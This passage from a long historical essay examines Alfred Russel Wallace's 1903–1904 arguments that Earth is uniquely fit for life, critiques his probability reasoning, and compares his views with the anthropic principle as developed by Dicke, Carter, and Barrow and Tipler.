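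Most scientists now think the Moon formed after a body about the size of Mars struck the young Earth. Ocean basins open as the plates of the crust move apart, and almost all of their floor is less than 200 million years old. But Wallace was right that the crust under the oceans is thinner and denser than the continents, and that the two do not simply change places. He was wrong to say that a tenth more water would submerge almost all the land. That much water would raise the sea by less than 1,400 feet. Since he gave the mean height of the land as 2,250 feet, more than a third of the land's volume would still be above water.

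Wallace based his argument about dust on an experiment in which steam formed a cloud at once in a vessel of ordinary air but stayed invisible in air filtered through cotton wool, because cloud droplets need particles to form on. He reasoned that without dust there would be no rain, only heavy dews and torrents on the mountains, and that deserts and volcanoes, the main sources of dust, were therefore necessary to life. In the article, he believed he was the first to point out this use for them. But sea spray and gases from plankton and plants also supply plenty of particles, so rain does not depend on deserts or volcanoes.

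Wallace thought that plants got most of their nitrogen from ammonia made by lightning, that lightning needed clouds, and that clouds needed dust. In fact, microbes supply most of the natural nitrogen that plants use, as agricultural chemists had begun to show in the 1880s.

### Venus, Mars and the other planets

Wallace excluded the outer planets as too cold and too gaseous, and Mercury as too small and too hot. In the article he suggested that Venus might be unfit simply because it has no large moon to raise tides. In the book he relied on a belief, common among astronomers at the time, that Venus always keeps the same face to the Sun. One half would then be scorching and the other cold enough to freeze all its water. F. R. Wegg-Prosser (1904), who reviewed the book in two parts for the *Dublin Review*, doubted that anyone could time the rotation of a planet covered in cloud. Radar later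 disproved the belief by showing that Venus turns slowly backwards, once in 243 days. Wallace was right that Venus is unfit for life but wrong about why, since its thick carbon dioxide keeps the surface at about 465 °C day and night.

Wallace excluded Mars because it has a ninth of Earth's mass, receives less than half as much sunlight and, in his view, has no water. He thought the polar caps were frozen carbon dioxide (then called carbonic acid) or some other frozen gas. Wegg-Prosser reported that Maunder welcomed this conclusion as a protest against fantasies about Martian engineers, but considered the evidence against water insufficient.

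Wallace returned to the subject in *Is Mars Habitable?* (1907), a reply to the American astronomer Percival Lowell, who believed that intelligent Martians had built canals. Wallace argued that spectroscopes had found no water vapour on Mars, that Lowell had greatly overestimated its temperature, and that its air was too thin for liquid water. A reviewer in *Nature* (February 1908) recalled that Wallace's 1903 book had "created quite a large perturbation in the thinking world".

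Wallace was right about the canals, which were an illusion, and about the cold and the thin air. Mars averages about −60 °C, and its air pressure is less than one per cent of Earth's. But the permanent polar caps are mostly water ice, and rivers and lakes existed there more than three billion years ago. In September 2025 Joel Hurowitz and colleagues reported that an ancient Martian mudstone contains minerals and organic matter that microbes might have left, although chemical reactions without life might also explain them.

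The French astronomer Camille Flammarion had suggested that life appears on different worlds in turn, on the Moon in the past, on Earth now and on Jupiter in the future. Wallace answered that the Sun had barely existed long enough for life to develop once. His argument fails because it relied on Kelvin's estimates of the Sun's age, which were too low.

### The appendix of 1904

Wegg-Prosser accepted the case against the other planets of the Solar System but thought the question of other stars was "in a state of profound uncertainty". Many critics took this position, and Wallace answered them in *An Additional Argument Dependent on the Theory of Evolution* (1904), the appendix to his fourth edition. *A Great Problem* (1904), a review in the Adelaide *Register*, quoted his explanation that he had left evolution out of the first edition partly for lack of time. Wallace now thought the evolutionary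 argument was perhaps the stronger of the two.

Wallace opens the appendix by supposing, as an illustration, that life needs fifty conditions at once and that the odds against each are only ten to one. He gave the odds against all fifty as a million raised to the eighth power, or 10⁴⁸. The figure would be 10⁵⁰ if each condition had one chance in ten, and about 10⁵² if it had one chance in eleven, which is the strict meaning of ten to one against.

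He then argued that no species arises twice, because no two environments are ever identical. Humanity, in his account, is the last link in a chain of about a million distinct modifications, and humans would not exist if any species in the chain had died out or changed differently. He put the odds against this history repeating at a hundred million to one. He now put the odds against the physical conditions at only a million to one, without explaining why he had dropped the earlier figure. Multiplying the two gave odds of a hundred million million (10¹⁴) to one.

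These odds are for a single planet. Multiplying them by the number of planets gives the expected number of other humanities, but Wallace did not do this. The table assumes one candidate planet for each star.

| Stars | Expected humanities elsewhere, at 1 in 10¹⁴ | Expected planets with all fifty conditions, at 1 in 10⁴⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million (Wallace's universe in 1903) | 0.000001 | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
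| 100,000 to 400,000 million (the Galaxy) | 0.001 to 0.004 | about 10⁻³⁷ |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ (the observable universe) | 100 million to 10,000 million | 10⁻²⁶ to 10⁻²⁴ |

At odds of 10¹⁴ to one, the chance of a second humanity in the universe Wallace believed in is one in a million, which easily supports his conclusion. A second humanity is also unlikely in the Galaxy as astronomers now know it. But these odds imply an average of one humanity per 10¹⁴ stars, the number in several hundred to a thousand galaxies like ours, and the observable universe contains far more. With his earlier figure of 10⁴⁸, humanity would be alone even there. The conclusion therefore depends on which of the two guesses he uses, and he gave no measurements to support either.

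Wallace's figure of one in a hundred million for evolution does not fit his own description of it. If a million modifications all had to recur, each would need to be about 99.998 per cent certain to give that figure, and Wallace did not believe they were. Even at 99.9 per cent each, the chance of repeating them all would be about one in 10⁴³⁴.

### Multiplying conditions that depend on each other

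Multiplying chances gives the right answer only if the events are independent, or if each chance already takes the earlier events into account, as in P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Wallace came close to meeting the second condition when he wrote of the chances against each condition for life "occurring simultaneously with the rest". But he didn't explain why the odds against each should still be ten to one once the others were in place, and in the book he had said that many of the conditions "act and react on each other". By his account, a planet's mass largely determines its air, the density of the air determines how much dust it carries, dust makes clouds possible, and clouds produce lightning.

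If nine conditions each have one chance in ten and are independent, one planet in a thousand million meets them all. If only three are independent, and each of the other six has an even chance once those three are met, one in 64,000 does. Dependence can also make life less likely. Wallace thought that a planet massive enough to hold much denser air would also hold too much water.

His evidence that each condition was improbable had the same weakness. He pointed out that most of them are missing on every other planet in the Solar System. But Mars is cold, dry and almost airless largely because it is small and far from the Sun, so counting each of these defects separately counts the same causes several times.

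In a *Daily Mail* reply to the physicist Oliver Lodge, the novelist H. G. Wells and the chemist William Ramsay, Wallace called his argument cumulative and said that each further condition would enormously increase the improbability. But a condition that follows from the others adds no improbability, and one that life could do without does not belong on the list. Saleeby, in *Shackled Omnipotence* (1903), accused him of inverting biology by having the world adapted to life instead of life to its environment. John Grier Hibben (1904), a philosopher at Princeton, argued similarly in his *Philosophical Review* notice that conditions that seem essential on Earth might prove unessential elsewhere.

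### Another humanity or another intelligence

Most of the appendix proves that the exact ancestry of *Homo sapiens* will not recur, which few believers in other worlds would have denied. Another line of descent might still lead to reason, language and technology. Hibben raised this possibility too, suggesting that minds might exist in forms quite unlike a brain.

Wallace saw the objection and gave two answers. The first was that human intelligence required a combination of an upright posture that freed the hands, vocal organs capable of speech, and an exceptional brain. The second was that no other animal had come near it. He wrote that dogs, horses, elephants and apes had each reached a limit and showed no sign of progressing further.

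Biologists still debate whether anything like humans would evolve again, in terms of contingency and convergence. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if the history of life restarted from an early point, small accidents would change its course, and probably nothing like humans would appear. Simon Conway Morris replied in *Life's Solution* (2003) that evolution repeatedly produces similar traits. For example, octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, and complex intelligence appeared in apes, dolphins and crows. In 2025 Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues reported that birds and mammals build similar sensory circuits in the brain from cells that develop differently, which suggests that the circuits evolved independently.

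Wallace's second answer has some support. He had imagined the eastern and western hemispheres completely isolated from each other, and doubted that humans would arise in both. In 2008 Charles Lineweaver used real cases of isolation. Australia, South America, Madagascar and New Zealand each had tens of millions of years of largely separate evolution, and none produced a technological species. These four cases suggest that such intelligence is not a routine outcome, but they are too few to test odds of a hundred million to one. The absence of rivals today is weaker evidence, because the first species to develop technology can take over the planet before another develops it. Extinction can also hide earlier cases. Geerat Vermeij found in 2006 that supposedly unique innovations are on average much older than repeated ones, and suggested that some may look unique only because evidence of other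 instances has disappeared.

Wallace addressed his calculation only to people who believed that natural laws alone had produced humanity. He told those who thought a Creator had planned many humanities that people can know the Creator's purposes only from the facts, and that only one line of evolution on Earth had led to man.

### What astronomers can now measure

In 1903 nobody knew of a planet around any other star like the Sun. The astronomer J. E. Gore had guessed that ten million stars closely resemble it and that one in ten has a suitable planet, which makes a million habitable worlds. Wallace reduced this number by ruling out small stars, which he thought would cool too soon, and close pairs of stars, which he expected to disrupt any planets. But small stars last much longer than the Sun, and astronomers have since found planets circling both members of a close pair.

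By September 2025, NASA's count of confirmed planets outside the Solar System had passed 6,000. Using data from the Kepler space telescope, Steve Bryson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that Sun-like stars have on average between 0.37 and 0.60 rocky planets in the habitable zone, or between about 0.16 and 1.5 when uncertainties are included. Gore's guess was therefore plausible, and the table's figure of one candidate planet per star is a reasonable round number.

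The best individual candidates are still uncertain. In January 2026 Alexander Venner and colleagues reported a possible planet, HD 137010 b, with nearly the same diameter as Earth and probably a year of similar length. They had seen it pass in front of its star only once, and it receives less than a third as much light as Earth. The James Webb Space Telescope has examined several of the seven rocky planets of TRAPPIST-1, a small red star 40 light-years away. In August 2025 Caroline Piaulet-Ghorayeb and colleagues reported no sign of an Earth-like atmosphere on planet d. The next month, Néstor Espinoza, Ana Glidden and colleagues ruled out a thick hydrogen atmosphere on planet e, which lies in the habitable zone, but could not tell whether it has a nitrogen-rich atmosphere or is bare rock.

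Astronomers can measure two of the conditions Wallace listed, distance from the star for thousands of planets and mass for many of them. They are only beginning to test for air on rocky planets in temperate orbits, and they do not know how far such planets are tilted or whether the planets have oceans, dry land, dust or lightning. Some researchers still judge what life requires from Earth, the only inhabited planet known, as Wallace did. In 2024 Robert Stern and Taras Gerya argued that advanced life needs oceans, continents and plate tectonics lasting more than 500 million years. They multiplied their estimates for these requirements and concluded that at most 0.2 per cent of planets with life would produce a civilisation, and possibly fewer than 0.003 per cent.

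## How far Wallace anticipated the anthropic principle

Earth is a very small and biased sample of planets. It had to suit life before anyone could study it, so its inhabitants would find it suitable however rare such planets were. In its more modest form, the anthropic principle is a rule for allowing for this bias. In *The Road to the Anthropic Principle*, the historian of science Helge Kragh (2010) suggests dating the principle to 12 September 1973, when the physicist Brandon Carter introduced the name in a talk to astronomers in Poland.

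### Dicke and the age of the universe

The reasoning behind the anthropic principle is older than the name and began with a puzzle about large numbers. In 1937 the physicist Paul Dirac noticed that the electrical attraction between a proton and an electron is about 10³⁹ times as strong as their gravitational attraction. The age of the universe, in units of the time light takes to cross an electron, is also about 10³⁹. Dirac did not believe that two such large numbers could agree by accident. Since the age keeps growing, he proposed that gravity weakens as the universe gets older, which would keep the two numbers about equal.

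Robert Dicke of Princeton University found a gap in this argument. Dirac had assumed that people might be looking at the universe at any moment in its history. But living things need carbon, which stars have to produce and scatter first, and a star that is still shining. Observers will therefore find that the universe's age is roughly the lifetime of a star. Dicke wrote in 1957 that its present age is "not random but conditioned by biological factors".

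In 1961 he compared two numbers. In the version that Kragh gives, *M* is the mass of a proton, *G* the gravitational constant, *c* the speed of light, ħ Planck's constant divided by 2π, and *T* the age of the universe:

*N*₁ = ħ*c*/*GM*² ≈ 2 × 10³⁸

*N*₂ = *T* ÷ (ħ/*Mc*²) ≈ 10⁴²

A star's lifetime is roughly *N*₁ × ħ/*Mc*². If *T* has to be close to that lifetime, then *N*₂ has to be close to *N*₁, and there is no need to suppose that gravity weakens. The match is loose, since the two numbers differ by a factor of 5,000. The formula gives a lifetime of only about four million years, which is right for the heaviest stars but far too short for the Sun. Still, Dicke's argument explains why both numbers are enormous together. It does not explain the age itself, and Dicke did not infer design from the coincidence.

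### The weak and strong principles

Carter generalised Dicke's point, saying that our location in the universe, in time as well as in space, is "necessarily privileged", at least in that it has to be one where observers can exist. The physicists Barrow and Tipler (1986) gave a longer definition in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*. Their weak anthropic principle states that the observed values of physical quantities are not all equally probable, because people can observe only values that allow carbon-based life to evolve somewhere and leave it enough time to have done so. They compare this bias to that of a ratcatcher who says that all rats are more than six inches long because he has never caught a shorter one, when his traps may be unable to catch shorter rats.

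Barrow and Tipler called the weak principle uncontroversial but denied that it was powerless, whereas a review in The New York Review of Books called it a trivial tautology and said that they readily admitted this. Barrow and Tipler's example was the steady-state theory, in which the universe has no beginning and always looks much the same. In such a universe, the time scale of the expansion has no reason to match the lifetime of a star. Dicke's argument explains the match in a universe with a beginning, so the match was evidence against the steady-state theory even before direct observations ruled it out.

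Carter's strong anthropic principle concerns the universe and its laws, not where observers find themselves. It states that the universe must allow observers to appear in it at some point. Carter proposed it because of fine-tuning, the apparent dependence of life on physical quantities lying within narrow ranges. For example, carbon atoms could not exist if the relative strengths of the nuclear and electromagnetic forces were slightly different.

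Barrow and Tipler describe three interpretations of the word "must". Someone may have designed the universe to produce observers, observers may be needed to bring a universe into being, or our universe may require an ensemble of other, different universes. They call the design interpretation religious and say it does not seem open to proof or disproof.

### Wallace in Barrow and Tipler's book

People often connect Wallace with the anthropic principle by citing Barrow and Tipler's book, which has long chapters on the principle's history. Its index has no entry for him. On page 83, Barrow and Tipler mention in passing that he developed the theory of natural selection in parallel with Darwin, but they do not quote him there or credit him with any anthropic argument. The index may have missed other mentions, but anyone who cites the book for Wallace's role should be able to give a page number.

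They trace the modern weak principle to people other than Wallace. In their account, it first re-emerged in 1955, when G. J. Whitrow argued that the three dimensions of space are connected with the existence of observers. They based their own definition partly on his work and partly on Dicke's.

### The "vast and complex universe"

Those who call Wallace a forerunner usually quote one sentence from the last chapter of his book. New World Encyclopedia's *Anthropic principle*, for example, states that he anticipated the weak principle and begins the quotation at "Such a vast and complex universe". In the full sentence, Wallace wrote that there is "no inconceivability" and "no improbability even" in the idea that such a vast and complex universe "may have been absolutely required" to produce a world fit for man. He was defending the idea as reasonable, but the shortened quotation makes him sound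 as if he were asserting it.

The sentence comes at the end of chapter XVI's main argument, just before a summary. Seven pages later, Wallace lists the six conclusions he thinks he has proved or made very probable. They include the finite universe, the central Sun and the absence of life elsewhere, but not the claim that life required so large a universe.

Wallace's mechanism was the infall of matter, which he thought kept the Sun hot. In his account, a large universe could supply matter from far enough away to arrive at high speed, and the Milky Way kept the inflow gentle by holding most of that matter back. The universe's size and shape and the Sun's position therefore all helped to keep the Sun steady.

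The modern argument is that a universe containing life must be old, and therefore large. Barrow and Tipler explain that the early universe produced hydrogen and helium but not carbon, nitrogen, oxygen or phosphorus. Stars needed more than ten billion years to make and scatter these elements. The universe was expanding all that time, so by now it must be at least ten billion light-years across. In an expanding universe, the mass within view at age *t* is roughly *c*³*t*/*G*. A universe with only one galaxy's matter could make a hundred billion suns, but it would have been expanding for less than a year. By the same rule, a universe with the matter of Wallace's 100 million stars would be about eight minutes old.

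Remote matter therefore has a different role in the two arguments. In Wallace's argument, the Sun would go cold without it, whereas in the modern argument the distant galaxies do nothing for life on Earth, and their distance only indicates how much time has passed.

Wallace, like Barrow and Tipler, was answering the complaint that so large a universe is out of all proportion to one inhabited planet. In the 1903 article he replied that nothing is out of proportion if the end is great enough and the means are the best or the only ones. In the book he pointed out that an oak drops millions of acorns to leave one successor. Barrow and Tipler write that the universe has to be as big as it is to support "just one lonely outpost of life", so its size is not a good reason to expect many civilisations. That argument would hold even if life were common, but elsewhere in their book they come close to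 Wallace's conclusion. They argue that the Galaxy probably contains no other species able to communicate between the stars, and they report a consensus among evolutionary biologists that intelligence like ours is unlikely to have arisen on any other planet in the visible universe.

### Conditions, causes and purposes

Wallace inferred that life requires special conditions, that the Sun's central position is causally connected with life, and that the universe exists for the sake of man. Each inference needs separate evidence. Dicke would have accepted the first, as would almost everyone else discussed in this report.

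The inference about position is closer to the weak principle than it may seem. Barrow and Tipler consider a universe that has a centre and is fit for life only near it, a possibility raised by the cosmologist George Ellis. They say the weak principle would be a good explanation of why observers in such a universe find themselves in the middle. Wallace believed that he lived in a universe like that, but he was asking why the Sun is at the centre, whereas the weak principle explains why observers are there. The Milky Way forms a great circle as seen from Earth, and he wrote in the article that people who could look at this fact "from the outside, as it were" would suppose a causal connection between the Solar System and the Galaxy.

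Wallace knew that even if life does need to be at the centre, it does not follow that the universe exists for man. In the article he allowed that the connection might have arisen by "one in a thousand million chances" over almost infinite time. He also described the materialist view, in which matter goes through an almost infinite number of combinations that lead to nothing before one of them produces life. This is half of a selection argument, but it lacks the step that only a combination that produces life can contain anyone to be surprised by it.

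In the book, Wallace expected most scientists to accept his evidence and call the result a fortunate coincidence. He imagined them saying that a slightly different history might have produced a thousand inhabited planets or none. They would add that life must have been possible, since it has appeared, and so was sure to appear at some time or place. That reasoning is faulty, because a possible event is certain only if there are enough opportunities for it.

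Wallace thought that a larger group, those who hold that mind is superior to matter, would see "no difficulty in going a little further" and believe that the universe came into existence for this very purpose. He put himself in neither group at this point, but the rest of the chapter leaves little doubt that he sympathized with the larger one. He called the stellar universe a "sufficiently spacious workshop" for producing Earth and then man. The belief that the universe has this purpose corresponds to the design interpretation of the strong principle. But it does not involve fine-tuning, since Wallace took the laws of nature to be the same everywhere and never asked what would happen if they were different.

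A few pages from the end of the book, Wallace came surprisingly near to a modern explanation of fine-tuning. He wrote that there probably are other universes, perhaps with other kinds of matter and "subject to other laws". Many physicists now explain fine-tuning by supposing that there are many universes with different laws, so that observers will find themselves in one that allows life. In 1965 the Cambridge biologist Charles Pantin, whom Barrow and Tipler quote, called this "a solution analogous to the principle of Natural Selection". Wallace, as co-discoverer of natural selection, might have been expected to make that comparison, but he mentioned other universes only to argue that an infinite creation would be varied, and that filling it with copies of our own would be a "low conception of infinite power".

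### Preston and Boltzmann

Others had already argued from selection. In 1879 the British physicist and telegraph engineer Samuel Tolver Preston suggested that our part of the universe might be exceptionally hot. Kragh reports that Preston reasoned "from the fact of our being in existence" that we must be in a part that suits life. Wallace needed the same argument, applied to position instead of temperature. If only the centre suits life, living observers will be at the centre, and we don't need luck or purpose to explain why they are there.

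The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann tried to explain why the visible world is far from thermal equilibrium, the state towards which matter left to itself drifts, in which temperatures even out and little happens. In 1895 he suggested that the universe as a whole is in equilibrium, but is large enough for some region to be as orderly as ours by chance. Kragh adds that, for Boltzmann, we see such an unlikely region only because our existence depends on it. However, the passage Kragh quotes contains only the claim that such regions probably exist. Preston is therefore the clearer forerunner of the weak principle, and he wrote 24 years before Wallace.

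### What a central position would have shown

The following example uses selection reasoning to test Wallace's inference. It is a reconstruction, since he never set out his argument in this form. Suppose 100 million stars evenly fill a sphere, 100 of them are central, and all are equally suitable for life apart from any effect of position. The table gives the chance that observers will find themselves at one of the 100 central stars.

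| Hypothesis | Chance of a central position |
|---|---|
| Position is irrelevant to life | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Life is impossible in the outer half of the radius | 1 in 125,000 |
| Life needs the centre | 1 |
| A Mind intended life to arise at the centre | 1 |

Finding ourselves at the centre would favour "life needs the centre" over "position is irrelevant" by a million to one. Someone who had thought the odds were a thousand to one against life needing the centre should then think them a thousand to one in favour. Wallace was therefore right that a central position would call for an explanation. But it would not show purpose, because the last two hypotheses make the central position equally certain. Nor would it show that ours is the only inhabited planet, since all 100 central stars might have inhabited planets.

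Wallace's evidence was much weaker than the evidence in the example. His diagram puts the Sun thirty light-years from the centre of a Milky Way 1,800 light-years in radius. If stars evenly fill a flat disc, one in 3,600 of them is that close, so finding the Sun there would favour the view that life needs the centre by 3,600 to one. But Wallace only assumed the Sun was there. The even width of the Milky Way showed at most that the Sun lies within a third of the radius from the centre, where a ninth of the stars would be, which reduces the odds to nine to one. Even these odds disappear once one allows for the choice of stars and the unseen dust, which Wallace had not checked for. They would have made observers almost anywhere in the disc seem central, whether or not life needs the centre.

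The same method shows why we cannot infer from our own existence how common life is. Every intelligent observer lives on an inhabited planet, whether one planet in ten has intelligent inhabitants or only one in 10²⁰. Finding life on Earth therefore does not help decide between these figures, provided that there are enough planets to make at least one inhabited planet likely.

This condition is a problem for Wallace's chance reading. Selection explains why we find ourselves in a place where humanity arose, but only if the universe offered enough opportunities for that to be likely somewhere. Wallace had insisted on a finite universe, which offered too few. By his 1904 odds, it had only about one chance in a million of producing humanity even once.

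Better evidence comes from cases that people could have observed whatever the outcome, such as the other planets or other branches of the tree of life. Barrow and Tipler quote the biologist Ernst Mayr, who used such evidence when he pointed out that eyes have evolved independently at least forty times and human-like intelligence only once.

### The time that evolution took

Wallace's reasoning is most anthropic when he discusses the Sun's heat. The geological record showed that life had taken longer to develop than contraction could have kept the Sun hot, so he looked for "some mode of keeping up the sun's heat" that would allow enough time. He was inferring an unknown physical process from the fact that life had developed. The form of this argument was sound, although the process he proposed, infalling matter, was wrong. The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin had argued the same way in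 1899 and suggested that atoms might contain great stores of energy. Barrow and Tipler say that the dispute over Earth's age led to the first modern prediction from an anthropic principle.

In his answer to Flammarion elsewhere in the book, Wallace used the physicists' short time scale unchanged and argued that there was "no time to spare", because life on Earth had used the Sun's entire past. He never reconciled this with the infalling matter, which was meant to make the Sun last longer.

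In 1983 Carter also started from a match between the time evolution took and the time available, but he explained it by selection. Suppose that intelligence depends on *n* steps, each so improbable that it would usually take much longer than the planet remains habitable. On the few planets where all the steps finish within the habitable period *T*, the chance that they have finished by an earlier time *t* is (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. The average finishing time is then *n*/(*n* + 1) of the period, which is halfway through for one step, two-thirds of the way for two, and five-sixths for five. Observers should therefore expect to have arrived fairly late, even though the process has no natural length that happens to fit the life of their star.

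Humans appeared about 4.6 billion years into the Sun's life of some ten billion, so Carter concluded that there had been only one or two improbable steps on the way to intelligent life. If Earth will become too hot for complex life in about another billion years, humans appeared 82 per cent of the way through the available time, which suggests four or five steps. Like Wallace, Carter concluded that intelligent life is rare. But Wallace took life's long history as evidence of how much time life needs, whereas in Carter's model the steps could have happened quickly, and an early finish is unlikely only because they are improbable.

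In 2025 Daniel Mills and colleagues proposed that human evolution may have required no improbable steps. They argued that changes in Earth's environment, such as the rise of oxygen, made each new form of life possible in turn. Innovations that look unique may have had rivals that were lost or suppressed. In that case humans appeared once conditions on Earth allowed it, and their late arrival is not evidence that intelligence is rare.

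### The historians' verdicts

Kragh includes Wallace among the principle's early relatives but warns that one can find anticipations of it before 1960 "only with a considerable amount of hindsight". The warning fits the evidence, since neither Carter's principle nor Dicke's argument depends on anything in Wallace. Kragh is less reliable on what Wallace believed. He says Wallace claimed that a universe without humans would be an absurdity, but in the book Wallace described the view that there might have been no inhabited planets without objecting to it.

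Charles H. Smith, who edits Wallace's writings, goes further and calls him "perhaps the first important purveyor" of the anthropic principle. He bases this on Wallace's belief that nature shows purpose and his attempt to study that purpose scientifically. The description fits the design interpretation of the strong principle, but not the weak principle, which involves no purpose. Older design arguments also have a claim to have anticipated the design interpretation.

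The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould treated Wallace's argument as a cautionary example. He wrote his essay *Mind and Supermind* in response to modern supporters of the anthropic principle, especially the physicist Freeman Dyson. *Privileged Planet, Mk. 1*, a Panda's Thumb blog post about a later book on design, quotes his main objection. Wallace had argued for design from a small universe with the Sun near its centre, and eighty years later people were drawing the same conclusion from a completely different picture of the universe. Gould suggested that the appeal of an argument that fits such different facts may be emotional.

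Gould made Wallace sound more dogmatic than he was by having him conclude that intelligence "must have designed the universe". But Gould's objection is a good one against anyone who infers a designer from life's special conditions, because they could do so whatever those conditions were. It is much weaker against Dicke, who tied the age of the universe to the lifetimes of stars. His argument would have failed if astronomers had found the two to be wildly different.
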